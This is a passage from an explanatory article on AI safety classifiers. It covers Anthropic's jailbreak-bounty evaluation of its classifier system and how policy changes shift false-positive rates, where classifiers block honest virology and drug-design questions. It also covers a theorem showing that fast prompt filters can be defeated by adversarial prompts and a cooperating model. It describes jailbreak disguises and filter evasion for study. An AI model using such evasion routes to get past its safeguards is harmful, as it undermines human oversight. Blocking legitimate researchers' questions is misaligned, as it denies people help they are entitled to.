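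The probe takes almost no extra compute because it uses numbers Claude has already computed. The probe and the language model also have less overlap in their mistakes than two language models do, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

To test robustness, Anthropic paid people to look for jailbreaks that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems:

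| System | Computing cost, first version = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and response together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with the probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and easy to verify. Anthropic says the final system costs about 1% as much as running Claude Opus 4. The other two improvements are less certain.

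In the table where Cunningham and colleagues compare the systems directly, refusals fall by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Two of the systems refused less than the final one. Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%, but those figures are not directly comparable, because 0.38% is the increase in refusals on a sample of conversations and 0.05% is the share of all queries refused on live traffic in December 2025.

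The 0.05% refusal rate is also not exactly a false-positive rate, because some of the refused queries may have been real attempts to get forbidden help. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate should be no higher than about 0.05%. If the system caught 95 of 100 attacks among 1,000,000 queries, about 19% of its 500 refusals would be correct, compared with under 1% for a detector that rejects 1% of clean inputs.

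The search for jailbreaks was a form of adaptive test, because the participants could try an attack on the guarded model, see it fail and change it. The result is more informative than a static one, since detectors that did well on static tests have often not done as well on adaptive ones. The participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts against the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack that worked on all eight questions.

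One vulnerability is a small basis for a comparison. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would yield one or none about 12% of the time if attempts were independent. The participants also could not use the classifier's gradients. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the paid programme, using considerable effort and automated tools, found attacks against the third system in the table that worked on all the questions. Language models graded the answers using a checklist for each question, so the results also depend on a judge.

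An attack can also succeed only in part, because a disguise that gets past the classifier may make the model's answers worse. On a test of difficult science questions, two disguises that had worked against the first version of the classifier reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

### When the policy changes

Under a policy definition, an input can count as a positive even if nobody intended an attack. According to Anthropic's support pages, the classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 models block many questions about virology, toxicology and drug design because the answers could be used for harmful as well as useful purposes. The company does not recommend these models for professional biology research. A virologist with an honest question is not an attacker under Goodfellow's definition, which depends on intent, but the classifier is working as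 designed when it flags the question.

The set of positives can also change while the prompts stay the same. When the classifier flags a query to Fable 5, the system passes it to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that an update had reduced such switches for biology by about 85%. It describes this as a reduction in false positives and adds that the model can now help with a wider range of biology tasks. Either a more accurate classifier or a more permissive policy could produce this drop. An outside researcher would need the exact rules before and after the update to separate these effects.

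This makes it hard to compare error rates between developers, or between versions of one developer's classifier. A change of policy can alter the false-positive rate on the same set of prompts, even if the classifier applies the old and new policies perfectly.

### A theorem about prompt filters

A prompt filter decides whether to pass a prompt to a model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) ask whether an efficient filter can always be built for a model that its users do not trust. The filter's builders may send the model any prompts and study its answers, but the filter does not have full access to the model's internals when it is in use.

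Their main theorem makes three assumptions:

- Innocent prompts are varied. Formally, they come from a generator G with high entropy, which means that no small set of prompts accounts for most of its output.
- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that nobody can solve without a set, larger amount of computation. Cryptographers have proposed several, whose security rests on unproved but widely studied assumptions.

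By the theorem, for every such G there are an adversarial prompt generator G′, about as fast as G, and a model M′ that prompts from G′ can cause to produce harmful outputs. No filter of the permitted speed can distinguish these prompts from prompts by G.

Any such filter therefore rejects innocent and adversarial prompts at nearly the same rate, and its AUROC is close to 0.5. Detection also failed in the example with 10,000 weak coordinates, because attacked and clean inputs had identical distributions. In the theorem, the distributions of the two kinds of prompt may differ, but finding the difference takes more computation than the filter can do.

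Ball and colleagues defend the assumption about speed on practical grounds. If the filter were as powerful as the model, an operator could use the system that powers the filter instead of the untrusted model, and would also have to ask whether the filter was trustworthy.

By the theorem, for each source of innocent prompts, some model defeats every fast filter. Other models can be easy to filter. For example, if a model produces harmful output only when the prompt contains one particular password, a fast text search for that password is a perfect filter. The theorem's proof designs M′ specifically to defeat filters, and it does not address whether any ordinary language model behaves like M′.

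Ball and colleagues acknowledge that M′ may behave in a contrived way, but they still regard the result as a warning. Researchers cannot yet interpret large models well enough to rule out such behaviour, and weaknesses that once seemed contrived have later led to real attacks on cryptographic systems. The result is a reason not to claim that a prompt filter will work for every possible model, but it does not give the error rate of a particular filter on a particular model.

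Two further theorems cover more powerful filters, which may run for any polynomial amount of time, but in both theorems the model cooperates with the attacker. Ball and colleagues also extend their results to filters that rewrite prompts, a form of mitigation, and to filters that read the model's output. The result on output filters applies only where it is hard to judge whether an output is harmful because, as they note, such a filter is otherwise trivial to build.

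Anthropic's system is outside the main theorem's scope because it screens the response as well as the prompt and its probe uses the model's hidden representations. A company that buys access to another developer's model and can screen only the prompts is much closer to the theorem's setting.
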